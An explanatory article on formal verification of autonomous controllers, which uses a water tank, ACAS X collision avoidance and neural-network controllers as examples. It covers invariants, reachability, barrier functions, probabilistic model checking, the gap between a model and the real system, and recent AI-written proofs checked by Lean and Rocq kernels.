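# Verified guarantees for autonomous controllers with fixed causal models, and what happens to them when the environment changes

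## What does a proof about a controller promise?

An autonomous controller is the part of a machine that repeatedly reads measurements and chooses actions without a person approving each choice. Adaptive cruise control, for example, measures the gap to the car in front and sets the acceleration accordingly. A controller's environment is everything it acts on and everything that affects it. For cruise control, that includes the car's own engine and brakes, as well as the road and the driver ahead.

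Engineers mostly gain confidence in controllers by testing them. For some controllers, they can also prove mathematically that no sequence of events leads to a collision or an overflow. This is called formal verification. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes the usual procedure. A verifier takes a model of the system, a model of the environment and a property, and determines whether the property holds. If it doesn't, the verifier normally produces a counterexample, which is a run of the system in which the property fails. The inputs are all mathematical objects, so whether the property also holds for a real car on a real road is a separate question.

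### The water tank

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) builds up a small example that shows all the parts. A tank holds at most m litres and now contains x. A controller works the valves on an incoming and an outgoing pipe, each of which carries at most one litre per second, so the net inflow f is between −1 and 1. The level x is the system's state, meaning what one must know now to work out what can happen next. The controller measures x, picks f, and holds f constant until its next decision. Decisions may come at irregular intervals, but never more than T seconds apart, where T is the control period.

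The water level x changes according to the equation x′ = f, where x′ is its rate of change. This equation is part of the world model, an explicit mathematical description of how the environment's state changes under the controller's actions. The model also includes the limit on timing and the fact that the tank cannot hold a negative amount of water. The specification, a formal statement of the required behaviour, is 0 ≤ x ≤ m at all times.

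Clearly the controller cannot pick just any flow its pipes can carry. A full tank with f = 1 overflows at once. But the controller gets another chance within T seconds, so it only has to avoid using up the remaining room before then. That room is m − x, which gives the rule

f ≤ (m − x)/T.

If a 100-litre tank holds 97 litres and T = 5 seconds, the rule permits a net inflow of 0.6 litres per second. After five seconds at that rate, the level reaches exactly 100 litres and the rule permits no further net inflow. At 90 litres, the rule would permit 2 litres per second, which is more than the pipe can deliver, so only the pipe's limit matters.

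Mitsch and Platzer write the guarantee in differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that interact with continuously changing quantities. With T for the control period it reads:

0 ≤ x ≤ m ∧ T > 0 → [ ( f := ∗ ; ?(−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/T) ; t := 0 ; { x′ = f, t′ = 1 & x ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ T } )∗ ] (0 ≤ x ≤ m)

Inside the large brackets, f := ∗ assigns f any number, and the test after the question mark discards values that break the rule. The stopwatch t starts from zero, and the water flows for any length of time up to T. The outer star repeats the whole cycle any number of times, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The formula means that if the level starts between 0 and m, it stays there whichever permitted flows the controller picks and however many decisions it makes. The formula is provable because no permitted flow can fill the remaining room before the next decision.

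The formula omits the pipe's limit, f ≤ 1. This is harmless because a proof about a controller with more freedom than the pipes allow also covers one with less. For the same reason, the result applies to every controller that keeps to the rule, including a cautious one, a wasteful one or a neural network. The controller does nothing to ensure the lower half of the specification, 0 ≤ x. Mitsch and Platzer put x ≥ 0 into the model as a physical fact, and the proof follows directly from that assumption. The final line of a guarantee therefore doesn't show whether a clause holds because the controller ensures it or because the modeller assumed it.

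### Explicit, fixed and causal

The tank's model is written out, so anyone can derive consequences from it and see what it leaves out. Mitsch and Platzer themselves name two omissions, the influence of the water level on the flow and disturbances in the pipes. Writing out a model is easy for a tank, but Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can do it for a car in rush-hour traffic, where it may be impossible to define all the variables, let alone their possible behaviours.

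The model is also fixed, meaning that the designers settle m, T and x′ = f before deployment and do not revise them while the tank is running. A single proof can therefore cover every later decision, whereas a model that changed hourly would need a new proof every hour or a proof about how it changes. A fixed model can still allow more than one future. The tank's model leaves open which permitted flow the controller picks and exactly when it decides. To be on the safe side, designers often widen the range of behaviours a model allows, but Seshia and colleagues point out that if the range is too wide, the verifier reports failures that could never happen.

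The tank's model is causal because it consists of separate mechanisms, each of which determines one variable from others. Such a model predicts what happens when someone intervenes by setting a variable from outside. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) illustrates the difference with umbrellas: open umbrellas are good evidence of rain, but closing them does not stop it. Similarly, a log from a tank under the rule above never shows a full tank taking on more water. A program trained only on that log could predict that the level in a full tank never rises, which would be correct until someone opened the inlet by hand. The equation x′ = f gives the correct answer in that case too, because it describes the water and not the controller's rule.

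For systems with randomness, a causal model expresses this separateness as a product. It assigns the variables z₁, …, zₙ the joint probability ∏ pᵢ(zᵢ | paᵢ), with one factor for each variable given its direct causes paᵢ. An intervention on a variable replaces its factor and keeps all the others. Schölkopf and colleagues explain that one can read the causal structure directly from differential equations, but only if the equations describe the real mechanisms. Equations can track a system's behaviour well and still have no causal meaning, for instance when a hidden common cause drives two of the variables.

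An intervention in a model is an operation on symbols, so someone must also specify which real actions it represents. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) shows how this choice can make a model's predictions impossible to test. In its imagined dialogue, Sofia believes that A causes B and predicts that forcing B to 5 will leave A unchanged. Omar does something after which B is 5, but A has changed too. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well. If an action counts as an intervention on B alone only when A stays unchanged, her prediction can never fail, and a rival who believes that B causes A could defend himself in the same way. The tank's engineers face a smaller version of this problem. If the level rises faster than f, either x′ = f is wrong or the valve did not deliver f. Unless the engineers decide beforehand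 what counts as setting the flow, such as a reading on a flow meter, no observation can count as evidence against the equation.

### Why accurate prediction is not enough

Training a network on recordings may not replace writing down the equations, even if the network predicts accurately. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this on simulated planetary orbits, where the governing law is known. They trained a transformer, the network design behind today's language models, until it predicted positions accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it a little further to output the gravitational force at each point. A network that had learned Newton's law should have been able to do this from a few examples. Theirs produced inaccurate forces, and the law that best fitted them changed from one slice of the data to another.

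Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to design choices. The original network had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, with nothing at the start of training to indicate which bins were adjacent. They supplied continuous coordinates, added noise to the training inputs to keep errors from building up, and varied how many past positions the network could use. The network fitted ellipses, as Kepler had, when it could use a long history, but came to represent Newtonian forces when it was limited to the most recent positions. So a network can learn a mechanism from data, given constraints chosen by people with some idea of what mechanisms look like.

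More data of the same kind would not have been a substitute, at least for questions about changed laws. *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models* (Wang, Priye and colleagues, 2026) explains why. If a parameter θ, such as the strength of gravity, varies only within some range in the training data, countless functions fit the data equally well but differ outside that range. Supplying the form in which θ enters the dynamics, for instance θ·g(z) + h(z), where z is the state, removes this ambiguity. The network then learns g and h, and a new value of θ only has to be multiplied by g(z) and added to h(z). With such forms, networks of about nine thousand parameters responded correctly to unseen values in three simulated physical systems, while equally large networks without the structure did no better than chance. On parameters without a supplied form, the structured networks' errors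 were between 7 and a billion times larger than on familiar cases. *Physically Viable World Models* (2026) makes the related point that objects a robot handles can look the same throughout training but respond differently to a push because their density or friction differs.

A learned model, like a handwritten one, can therefore support a guarantee if something fixes its predictions about the effects of interventions. Whatever fixes those predictions is one of the guarantee's assumptions and should be listed with them.

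### From the model to the real tank

On October 5, 1960, the American missile-warning station at Thule, Greenland, indicated a large Soviet attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals, which the designers had not foreseen. Smith (1985) argues in *The Limits of Correctness* that a proof of the system's correctness would not have prevented the alarm, because such a proof relates a program to a model. Smith writes that there is no theory at all of the relation between the model and the world.

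The philosopher James Fetzer went further in 1988 and called program verification impossible in principle because it confuses mathematics with physical fact. Paulson (2025), who works in the field, replies in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that physicists also prove theorems about mathematical models, such as those of planets and black holes, and check the predictions. In Paulson's view, Fetzer's objection applies only to people who would give up testing, which verifiers do not. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel whose functions they have fully verified, still test its timing, its unverified configurations and the code whose correctness the proof assumes. This seems a sufficient answer to Fetzer, but it does not answer Smith. Paulson more or less grants Smith's point that nothing guarantees a model will fit tomorrow, however accurate it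 is today.

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, turn the gap into something engineers can work on. They separate an abstract guarantee, a proved statement about a model (here: a model guarantee), from an operational guarantee, which concerns the deployed system in its real environment. Assumptions join the two. An assumption in their sense has to be a condition that could hold and could also turn out false, which rules out phrases like "the environment behaves reasonably". Their rule is:

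(the model satisfies the guarantee) ∧ (the assumptions hold) ⇒ (the real system satisfies the guarantee)

The arrow points one way. If an assumption fails, the tank may well stay dry on the outside, but the proof no longer gives any reason to expect it. "All bets are off" is how Mitsch and Platzer put it. For the tank, the assumptions are these:

| Assumption | What has to be true of the real tank | Does it appear in the formula? |
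|---|---|---|
| Starting level | The level is between 0 and m when the controller takes over | Yes |
| Capacity | The tank really holds m litres | Only as the constant m |
| Flow | Nothing but f changes the level: no leak, no rain, no further pipe | Yes, as x′ = f |
| Actuation | The valves deliver the chosen f at once and hold it, whatever the level | No |
| Sensing | The measured level is the true level | No |
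| Timing | At most T seconds pass between decisions | Yes, as t ≤ T |
| Software | The running program picks only flows that the rule permits | The rule does, the program does not |

The sensing row is the easiest to overlook. The formula includes the level, x, but not the gauge that measures it, so the controller in the model acts on the exact value of x. If the real gauge reads two litres low, the tank can fill to two litres above m even though the proof is still correct.

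The operating domain is the stated set of conditions in which a system may run. Model error is the difference between what a model predicts and what the environment does. Seshia and colleagues want assumptions that the system itself can check as it runs. A program that checks them is called a runtime monitor, and a simpler fallback controller can take over when the monitor raises an alarm.

### Which assumptions engineers write down

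To find out what people in the field assume, Li and colleagues reviewed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls a physical process. Of these papers, 43 were about verification, 36 about control and 25 about keeping systems safe during operation. They found 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees.

The researchers coded the material using grounded theory, a qualitative research method in which categories are derived from the material rather than chosen in advance. They first marked every passage that stated a guarantee, an assumption behind it, or the consequence of a violation. They then developed tags for the assumptions and guarantees, merging and splitting them until they stopped changing. Each assumption received one or more of 14 tags, and each guarantee one or more of nine. Finally, the researchers sorted the assumption tags into four groups.

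Modelling assumptions made up 53.8 percent of the 637 tags. The choice of mathematical description alone accounted for 35.5 percent, and the description's fidelity to the physical system for another 14.3 percent. Sensing and perception together made up 8.5 percent. Assumptions about human behaviour were also rare, as were assumptions about neural networks, although many of the systems contained one. Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, at 27 percent, but perception made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind performance guarantees. Li and colleagues single out one exception, a controller whose designers state how many measurements may go missing in any window of a given length. They also found that many safety guarantees hold only if the system starts in one of a declared set of states, as the tank's does.

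Some of this reflects how they chose the papers. They left out research on human interaction and real-time scheduling, so few assumptions about people or timing could turn up. They concede that the broad tag for mathematical description may have included assumptions that belonged under sensing. Authors short of pages may also omit assumptions that they check in practice. The scarcity of sensing assumptions is harder to explain by the choice of papers, though, because every controller of this kind has to measure something. Even if a general modelling assumption covers sensing implicitly, an engineer who wants to reuse the result has no explicit sensing condition to test.

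### For all time, for a limited time, or with a probability

Guarantees differ in strength as well as in what they assume. The tank's guarantee holds for all time, because the outer star in the formula allows any number of decisions. Its proof uses an invariant, a set of states that the system never leaves once it is inside. For the tank, this set is the whole range from 0 to m.

A bounded guarantee covers a fixed number of steps or seconds. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, object that methods which analyse a neural network together with its physical surroundings tend to give time bounds of only seconds, while the safety of cruise control must not depend on the length of the trip. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*,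 argue that bounded-time guarantees matter more in practice because most real systems operate under time limits. A bounded guarantee is enough for a task that ends, such as a landing, if it lasts until the task is over. For a system that keeps running, a bounded guarantee can be renewed only if each period ends in a state where the proof applies again, and a proof that this always happens is already a guarantee for all time.

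A probabilistic guarantee has the form "the system stays safe with probability at least 1 − α". It suits systems with random disturbances, where planning for the worst case would rule out almost every action. The guarantee weakens the longer the system runs. If α = 0.001 per hour, adding the hourly risks gives an upper bound on the probability of failure that reaches 1 after a thousand hours, at which point the bound rules nothing out.

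Often nobody knows how the disturbances are distributed. Wu, Wagner and colleagues assume known dynamics and a finite set of independent samples of the disturbance, and they obtain a guarantee with two layers, which the field labels PAC, for "probably approximately correct":

Pr over samples { Pr over runs (safe) ≥ 1 − α } ≥ 1 − δ

Here α is the risk on a run, and δ is the risk that the procedure accepts a false certificate because the samples were too unrepresentative. Li and colleagues recommend this format for reporting uncertainty in general.

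Extending such a result to all time takes more than a larger sample, because finitely many samples constrain only finitely many disturbances. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) gets around this with a theorem. It assumes that the disturbances stay within a known bounded set and that every part of that set has some chance of occurring. The system can then have a positive probability of staying safe forever if and only if the safe region contains a robust invariant set, which no possible disturbance can push the system out of. Roughly, if some sequence of disturbances leads out of the safe region from every state in it, such a sequence will eventually occur. The paper's procedure therefore first looks for a robust invariant set, where safety is guaranteed even in the worst case, and this requires no knowledge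 of the probabilities. It then uses the samples to bound the probability of reaching that set within a limited time without leaving the safe region first.

α and δ bound the real risk only if the samples come from the same distribution that the system meets in operation. Li and colleagues use a condition of this kind, "no distribution shift", as their example of an assumption that relates the machine, its surroundings, the model and the data behind the model.

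## How is a guarantee verified against a fixed model?

A model guarantee covers every run of the model. Even the water tank has infinitely many runs, so an engineer can't simulate them all. Verifiers therefore use methods that cover whole sets of runs at once. Four are common in work on controllers: proof with an invariant, reachability analysis, barrier functions and probabilistic model checking. The tank is simple enough to try all four by hand.

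### Proof with an invariant

An invariant lets a verifier examine one cycle of the controller instead of every possible sequence of cycles. The tank's invariant is 0 ≤ x ≤ m, and the proof takes three steps:

1. The invariant holds at the start. The guarantee only concerns tanks that start with a level between 0 and m, so there is nothing to show.
2. Each cycle preserves the invariant. Let x₀ be the level when the controller picks f. After s seconds, with s no larger than T, the level is x₀ + f·s. If f is negative or zero, the level has not risen and is still at most m. If f is positive, the level is highest after the full T seconds, and the rule f ≤ (m − x₀)/T gives x₀ + f·T ≤ x₀ + (m − x₀) = m. The level cannot fall below 0 because the model includes x ≥ 0 as a physical fact.
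3. The invariant implies the specification. For the tank, the two are identical.

By induction, the level stays in range after any number of cycles. It also stays in range between decisions, because the second step holds for every s up to T.

Writing physical facts into a model needs care. Mitsch and Platzer point out that if the tank is empty and the controller picks a negative flow, the condition x ≥ 0 ends the run at once. The guarantee holds for that run only because no time passes. A real controller can leave the drain open on an empty tank, and the water stops flowing. This difference between the model and the real tank does no harm here, but a modeller who carelessly added x ≤ m to the physical facts would get an equally valid proof that the tank never overflows, whatever the controller did.

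For most systems the specification is not itself an invariant. For example, a car approaching a stationary obstacle at distance d might have the specification d > 0. If the car is one metre from the obstacle and travelling at 30 metres per second, it meets the specification but is about to crash. If the brakes slow the car by 6 metres per second every second, it needs 30²/(2 × 6) = 75 metres to stop. A suitable invariant is therefore d > v²/12, where v is the speed. Someone has to find that formula, and a delay in the brakes would change it.

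A theorem prover checks the argument mechanically. KeYmaera X, a prover for differential dynamic logic, takes the formula apart by fixed rules until only statements about real numbers remain. For the tank's second step, the remaining statement is:

0 ≤ x ≤ m ∧ T > 0 ∧ −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/T ∧ 0 ≤ s ≤ T ∧ x + f·s ≥ 0 → 0 ≤ x + f·s ≤ m

Some algorithms can decide any statement of this kind, but their worst-case running time grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables. For large models, people therefore often have to help with the arithmetic as well as the invariant. But the resulting proof holds for all time, and because m and T are still symbols, it covers tanks of every size.

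### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis checks safety one cycle at a time, without needing an invariant. The computer starts with the set of possible initial states and calculates an enclosure, a set that contains every state the system could be in after one cycle. It uses that enclosure to calculate the one for the next cycle, and so on. If no enclosure contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the cycles calculated. The computer calculates and checks enclosures for the moments between decisions in the same way.

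Suppose m = 100 litres, T = 5 seconds and the level starts between 90 and 92 litres. At those levels the pipes and the rule allow any flow from −1 to 1 litres per second, so after five seconds the level is between 85 and 97. For the next cycle, the crudest method combines the most extreme levels with the most extreme flows. A flow of 1 is allowed at 85 litres, so the method adds five litres to 97 and reports a possible overflow at 102. This is a false alarm, because the method ignores how the permitted flow depends on the level. At 97 litres the rule permits only 0.6 litres per second, so no run of the model goes from 97 to 102 litres in one cycle.

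Cutting the range of levels into narrow pieces and treating each piece separately reduces the error. With pieces w litres wide, the highest reported level is 100 + w. This takes little computation for a single variable, but with six variables, cutting each range into a hundred pieces produces 100⁶ boxes, or a trillion.

Enclosures also grow because computers store them as simple shapes. In a system with two variables whose state rotates by 45 degrees at every step, a square of possible states is tilted after one step, and the upright box around it is √2 times as wide as the square. The next step rotates the whole box, including the corners that no real state occupies, so the next box is √2 times as wide again. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, but the box is (√2)⁸ = 16 times as wide as the original square. More flexible shapes slow this growth but require more computation.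 If a new enclosure ever fits inside those already calculated, the system cannot reach any new states and the guarantee extends to all time, but growing enclosures often prevent this.

Complicated decisions also make verification harder. A controller that chooses between two modes in every cycle has about a million possible sequences of choices after 20 cycles, and each may need its own enclosures. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) address this by verifying the decision-making program separately from the physics. They feed the program every possible combination of incoming information and check that it never selects an option that its own stored "beliefs" class as unsafe. They state that the result concerns the system's decisions and not their external effects, so the physical side still needs a separate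 analysis.

### Barrier functions

A barrier function measures how far the system is from danger. For the tank, the obvious choice is the remaining room, h(x) = m − x, which is positive when there is room and negative after an overflow. The verifier has to show that

h′ ≥ −γ·h

where h′ is the rate at which h changes and γ is a positive constant. The condition lets the system approach the limit, but more and more slowly as it gets closer. At the limit itself h is 0, so h′ cannot be negative and the system cannot cross. If the condition holds at every instant, then after t seconds h is at least h(0)·e^(−γt), which is never negative if h(0) isn't.

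Since x′ = f, the tank's h′ is −f, and the condition becomes f ≤ γ·(m − x). With γ = 1/T, this is the rule Mitsch and Platzer's controller follows.

The choice of γ matters because the controller cannot adjust the flow at every instant. If γ is 1 per second and the tank holds 97 litres, the condition permits 3 litres per second, so the pipe can run at its full 1 litre per second. Holding that flow for five seconds brings the level to 102 litres. The condition was true when the controller chose the flow but became false two seconds later, when the level passed 99 litres. A controller that holds its choice for up to T seconds needs γ ≤ 1/T.

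The same method can also cover the bottom of the tank. With h(x) = x and γ = 1/T, the condition becomes f ≥ −x/T, so the controller ensures 0 ≤ x and the modeller no longer has to assume it. The two conditions never conflict, because f = 0 satisfies both. But for a car with weak brakes, the distance to the obstacle is a poor barrier function, because at high speed the available braking force may be too small to satisfy the condition. The verifier must therefore also show that in every safe state at least one available action satisfies the condition.

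Checking a barrier function doesn't require enclosures or solving differential equations, and the guarantee it gives has no time limit. The hard part is finding the function. Researchers often search among polynomials, but the number of coefficients rises quickly with the number of variables. A polynomial of degree four has 35 coefficients in three variables and 10,626 in twenty. Researchers also train neural networks as barrier functions, which makes the search easier, but the verifier must then prove an inequality about the network over the whole range of states. Disturbances add a term to h′, which the inequality must also cover.

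### Probabilistic model checking

When an environment has random events, a verifier can calculate the probability of a failure. The usual model is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, the actions available in each state, and the probabilities of the next states for each action.

A crude version of the tank has three states: normal, high and overflow. In each step, a normal tank becomes high with probability 0.2 and otherwise stays normal. When the tank is high, the controller can either hold the valves as they are or drain the tank. If it holds, the tank overflows with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays high. If it drains, the tank returns to normal with probability 0.85, but with probability 0.15 the drain jams and the tank overflows. An overflow is permanent. These probabilities are much too large for a real tank, but they keep the arithmetic short.

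To find the lowest possible risk of an overflow within three steps, the model checker works backwards from the end. With one step left, a high tank should hold, since 0.1 is less than 0.15. With two steps left, holding gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. Draining gives only 0.15, because a tank that has returned to normal cannot overflow in the single step that remains. Each new row of the table uses the lowest risks from the row above:

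| Steps left | Risk from normal | Risk from high if the controller holds | Risk from high if it drains | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.15 | Hold |
| 2 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 | 0.15 | Drain |
| 3 | 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.046 | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.235 | 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.02 = 0.167 | Drain |

Choosing the larger risk each time gives the overflow probability under the worst possible controller. From a normal start, this is 0.071, so under every controller in this model, a normal tank overflows within three steps with probability at most 0.071. Without a limit on the number of steps, the tank is certain to overflow eventually, because it keeps returning to the high state and has at least a 0.1 chance of overflowing each time.

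The calculation is simple, but it needs an entry for every state. Five measurements with a hundred levels each make ten billion states. Continuous quantities such as speed and distance also have to be rounded to a grid, so the result applies to the grid.

### Neural-network controllers

Engineers often want to use a neural network as the controller, and nobody can read a network's weights and see which rule it follows. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, describe a way to carry a proof over to one, which they apply to a highway-driving controller. They first prove a rule safe, as in the tank example, without mentioning any network. They then ask whether the network obeys the rule in every state that the invariant allows. For a tank network with output N(x), this means proving

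0 ≤ x ≤ m → −1 ≤ N(x) ≤ (m − x)/T

This formula contains no differential equation or repetition, because the earlier proof has dealt with both. The network's verifier therefore only has to compare inputs with outputs, and the guarantee still holds for all time.

Many networks are built from units that calculate max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs. Each unit is off when z is negative and on when it is positive. As long as no unit switches, the network's output is a linear function of its input, which is easy to check. For example, the network N(x) = 1 − 0.2·max(0, x − 95) has a single unit. With m = 100 and T = 5, its output is 1 up to 95 litres, where the rule permits at least 1. Above 95 litres the output is 20 − 0.2x, which is exactly what the rule permits, so the network passes at every level. If training had produced 96 instead of 95, the verifier would have found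 a counterexample at 96 litres, which a test of only levels below 95 would have missed. At 96 litres the output is 1 but the rule permits only 0.8, and five seconds later the tank contains 101 litres.

A network with n such units can have up to 2ⁿ patterns of on and off. Verifiers rule out many patterns at once, but the computation still grows steeply with the size of the network. The rules also get harder to check. According to Prebet and colleagues, rules from realistic models combine many cases and contain nonlinear arithmetic, and standard network verifiers support neither. Their work uses NCubeV, which was built for such rules. Verification can be worth the effort where no obvious fallback controller exists, because a verified network needs no program to check its individual actions during operation.

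### Searching and checking

Invariants, barrier functions and written-out proofs are all certificates, which are hard to find but comparatively easy to check. For example, finding the formula d > v²/12 takes some knowledge of braking, but checking that it works takes only algebra, whether an engineer derived it or a program guessed it. The search can therefore use any method, even one that is usually wrong, provided that a reliable checker examines the results.

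Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that proof writing is one of the best uses for language models because if a model invents nonsense, the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again. In proof systems such as Lean and Rocq, a small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by one of a short list of rules. People therefore have to trust the kernel, but not the far larger and less predictable program that searched for the proof.

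They also have to trust everything that the theorem leaves out. The blogger kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, tested a verified version of the compression library zlib with many generated inputs and found a buffer overflow, in which a program writes beyond the memory set aside for it. The error was in the Lean runtime, supporting code that the program needs to run but that the theorem about zlib did not cover.

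### Aircraft collision avoidance

The verification of ACAS X shows how these methods work on a real system. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to succeed TCAS, the collision-avoidance system from the 1970s. Both issue advisories that tell a pilot to climb, to descend, not to climb or not to descend. ACAS X is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) describes the system and the earlier proofs about it.

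ACAS X chooses among 16 advisories and "clear of conflict" by looking up scores in a table. Its developers calculated the scores from a Markov decision process, working backwards as with the three-state tank. A near-collision counts as a large loss and an advisory as a small one, since unnecessary alarms distract pilots. The core table divides a five-dimensional space into 29,212,664 regions, and a direct proof would have to cover at least half a trillion cases.

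Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues, in work published between 2015 and 2017, avoided the table. They asked from which positions and speeds an advisory is safe, whatever program issued it, and described those situations with a formula L. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) gives the form of their theorem:

(init ∧ L) → [ ( (advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion )∗ ] nocol

In each cycle, the system either issues a new advisory that passes the test L or keeps the current one. The pilot accelerates, the aircraft move, and the cycle repeats any number of times. The conclusion, nocol, means that no near-collision occurs. As with the tank, the theorem covers any program that follows the rule. Jeannin and colleagues proved it in the same logic.

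The theorem depends on strong assumptions about both aircraft. The pilot responds within a fixed delay, which the ACAS X specification sets at five seconds for a first advisory and three seconds for a strengthened one. The pilot then accelerates vertically at a quarter or more of the acceleration due to gravity (a third or more for strengthened advisories) and keeps to the advised climb or descent rate. The pilot may climb faster than the advisory requires, so L has to make every such flight path safe. The other aircraft, the intruder, flies in a straight line at constant speed.

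A worked example shows how much these numbers matter. Suppose two aircraft approach head-on at the same altitude, closing at 800 feet per second, and one is advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. It flies level for five seconds while the pilot reacts. It then accelerates for about 3.1 seconds, gaining 39 feet, and takes another 2.4 seconds at full climb rate to gain the rest of the 100 feet. In those roughly 10.5 seconds, the aircraft close by about 8,400 feet. With the 500-foot horizontal limit added, the advisory is safe only if it comes when they are at least 8,900 feet apart. If the pilot takes seven seconds to react, that distance grows by 1,600 feet. If the intruder also starts to climb at 25 feet per second at the same moment, the aircraft gain no vertical separation.

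Jeannin and colleagues compared their formula with the advisories given by the current version of ACAS X and found situations in which the advisory conflicted with the theorem. A pilot who obeys such an advisory may still end up in a near-collision if it stays in force. This does not always mean that a collision would follow, because the system can issue a second advisory in time. The researchers therefore also identified the situations in which a first advisory followed by a later one keeps the aircraft apart. Some conflict between the two approaches is expected, because the table minimises average losses while the theorem requires safety in every permitted case.

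Cleaveland and colleagues dropped the assumption that the intruder flies straight. They modelled the encounter as a game in which both aircraft make their own choices, and proved that the pilot has a winning strategy, meaning a way of flying that avoids a near-collision whatever the intruder does. The proof limits how sharply the intruder can manoeuvre, because no strategy can guarantee escape from a strictly more agile aircraft. It guarantees only that a suitable manoeuvre exists, which the pilot must then fly, whereas with a straight-flying intruder every way of obeying a safe advisory avoids a near-collision.

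### All environments within stated bounds

Cleaveland and colleagues use a single theorem to allow for many intruders. In *Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2026), Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues do something similar for a drone's surroundings. They note that engineers still mostly check drone missions by simulating a limited number of environments. This leaves a great deal untested, because a space of 4,000 cells with obstacles in three of them has more than ten billion possible arrangements.

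Ul Ain and colleagues instead treat the environment as an unknown. They describe the mission as a sequence of discrete steps, from the start through navigation to landing, with a failure state. The drone moves through a bounded three-dimensional space, using up its battery. The altitude limits and the positions of obstacles and no-fly zones are variables that can take any value within stated bounds. An SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetical conditions, then looks for a permitted environment in which some run of the mission violates the requirements.

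If the solver finds a solution, it supplies the environment and the drone's path through it, so the engineer can see what went wrong. If it shows that no solution exists, the mission succeeds in every environment within the bounds. This guarantee does not cover environments with more obstacles than the bounds allow, or hazards that nobody included in the model. The search time can grow exponentially with the size of the space, the number of obstacles or the number of steps.

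Verification still improves considerably on testing, particularly for rare combinations that an engineer would not think to simulate. Writing the bounds down also specifies the operating domain to which the result applies.

### The falling cost of proofs

For decades, the main obstacle to verifying ordinary software was the labour. Proving the seL4 operating-system kernel correct took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. Language models have now reduced this labour so much that researchers can verify software that was not written with proof in mind.

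The largest example by number of programs is Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026). With the company Theorem, Anthropic used its model Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. It started from existing fuzz tests, which run a library on many generated inputs and check for crashes. A fuzz test already specifies that the program should finish normally. Anthropic turned this requirement into a theorem about all inputs of a given size, not just those a test tries.

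EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes theorems about 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test passes data into a library. They state that no input under 64 megabytes causes a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude wrote the proofs and Rocq's kernel checked them. The work took a few weeks. Claude also fixed bugs it found along the way, some of which, according to Anthropic, had gone undetected for years. Claude found no proof for some other entry points.

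In November, Google DeepMind followed with proofs of more demanding properties for fewer programs. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proves that the reference software for the messaging protocol Signal has key security properties, such as authentication and forward secrecy, which protects old messages if someone later steals a key. DeepMind's AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, and Lean checked them all. The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines that Lean cannot verify and people have to trust, or about one for every 250 lines of proof. These lines contain the specifications and a description of how the processor executes each instruction.

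Those trusted lines correspond to the specification and the world model of an autonomous controller, and making the proof easier to produce does not make them more accurate. The Anthropic theorems, for instance, concern programs compiled for RISC-V processors and run as a single thread under a model of Linux with a fixed amount of memory. They do not apply to the same library compiled for a phone with a different type of processor, because that is a different program.

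Specifications can also be wrong. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, used AI agents to examine CLEVER, a set of programming tasks for testing whether AI systems can write verified code. They found arguably erroneous reference specifications in 80 of its 161 entries, all of which the benchmark's creators had accepted. The kernel will accept a valid proof that a program satisfies its specification even if the specification is wrong. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that the bottleneck has moved from proving to specifying and modelling. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in the remaining human work being valuable, but Sosso and colleagues' findings support this conclusion.

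The modelling problem is harder for a controller than for a software library. Manufacturers design processors to behave as their manuals describe, and they test each design against that description. A controller's model may have to describe water, other drivers or the weather, which nobody designed to match a set of equations. The checker confirms only that the conclusion follows from x′ = f, so it would accept the same proof even if the real tank had a leak that the equation left out.

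Fast proofs can still help indirectly. Engineers who find a leak can add it to the model and have a new proof within hours or days, where this might once have taken months. They can also remove assumptions one at a time to see which ones the guarantee depends on, or prove the result for a wider range of flows so that it still holds with a small leak. But they have to measure the tank to find the leak and its size.

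## Which environmental changes does a causal model survive?

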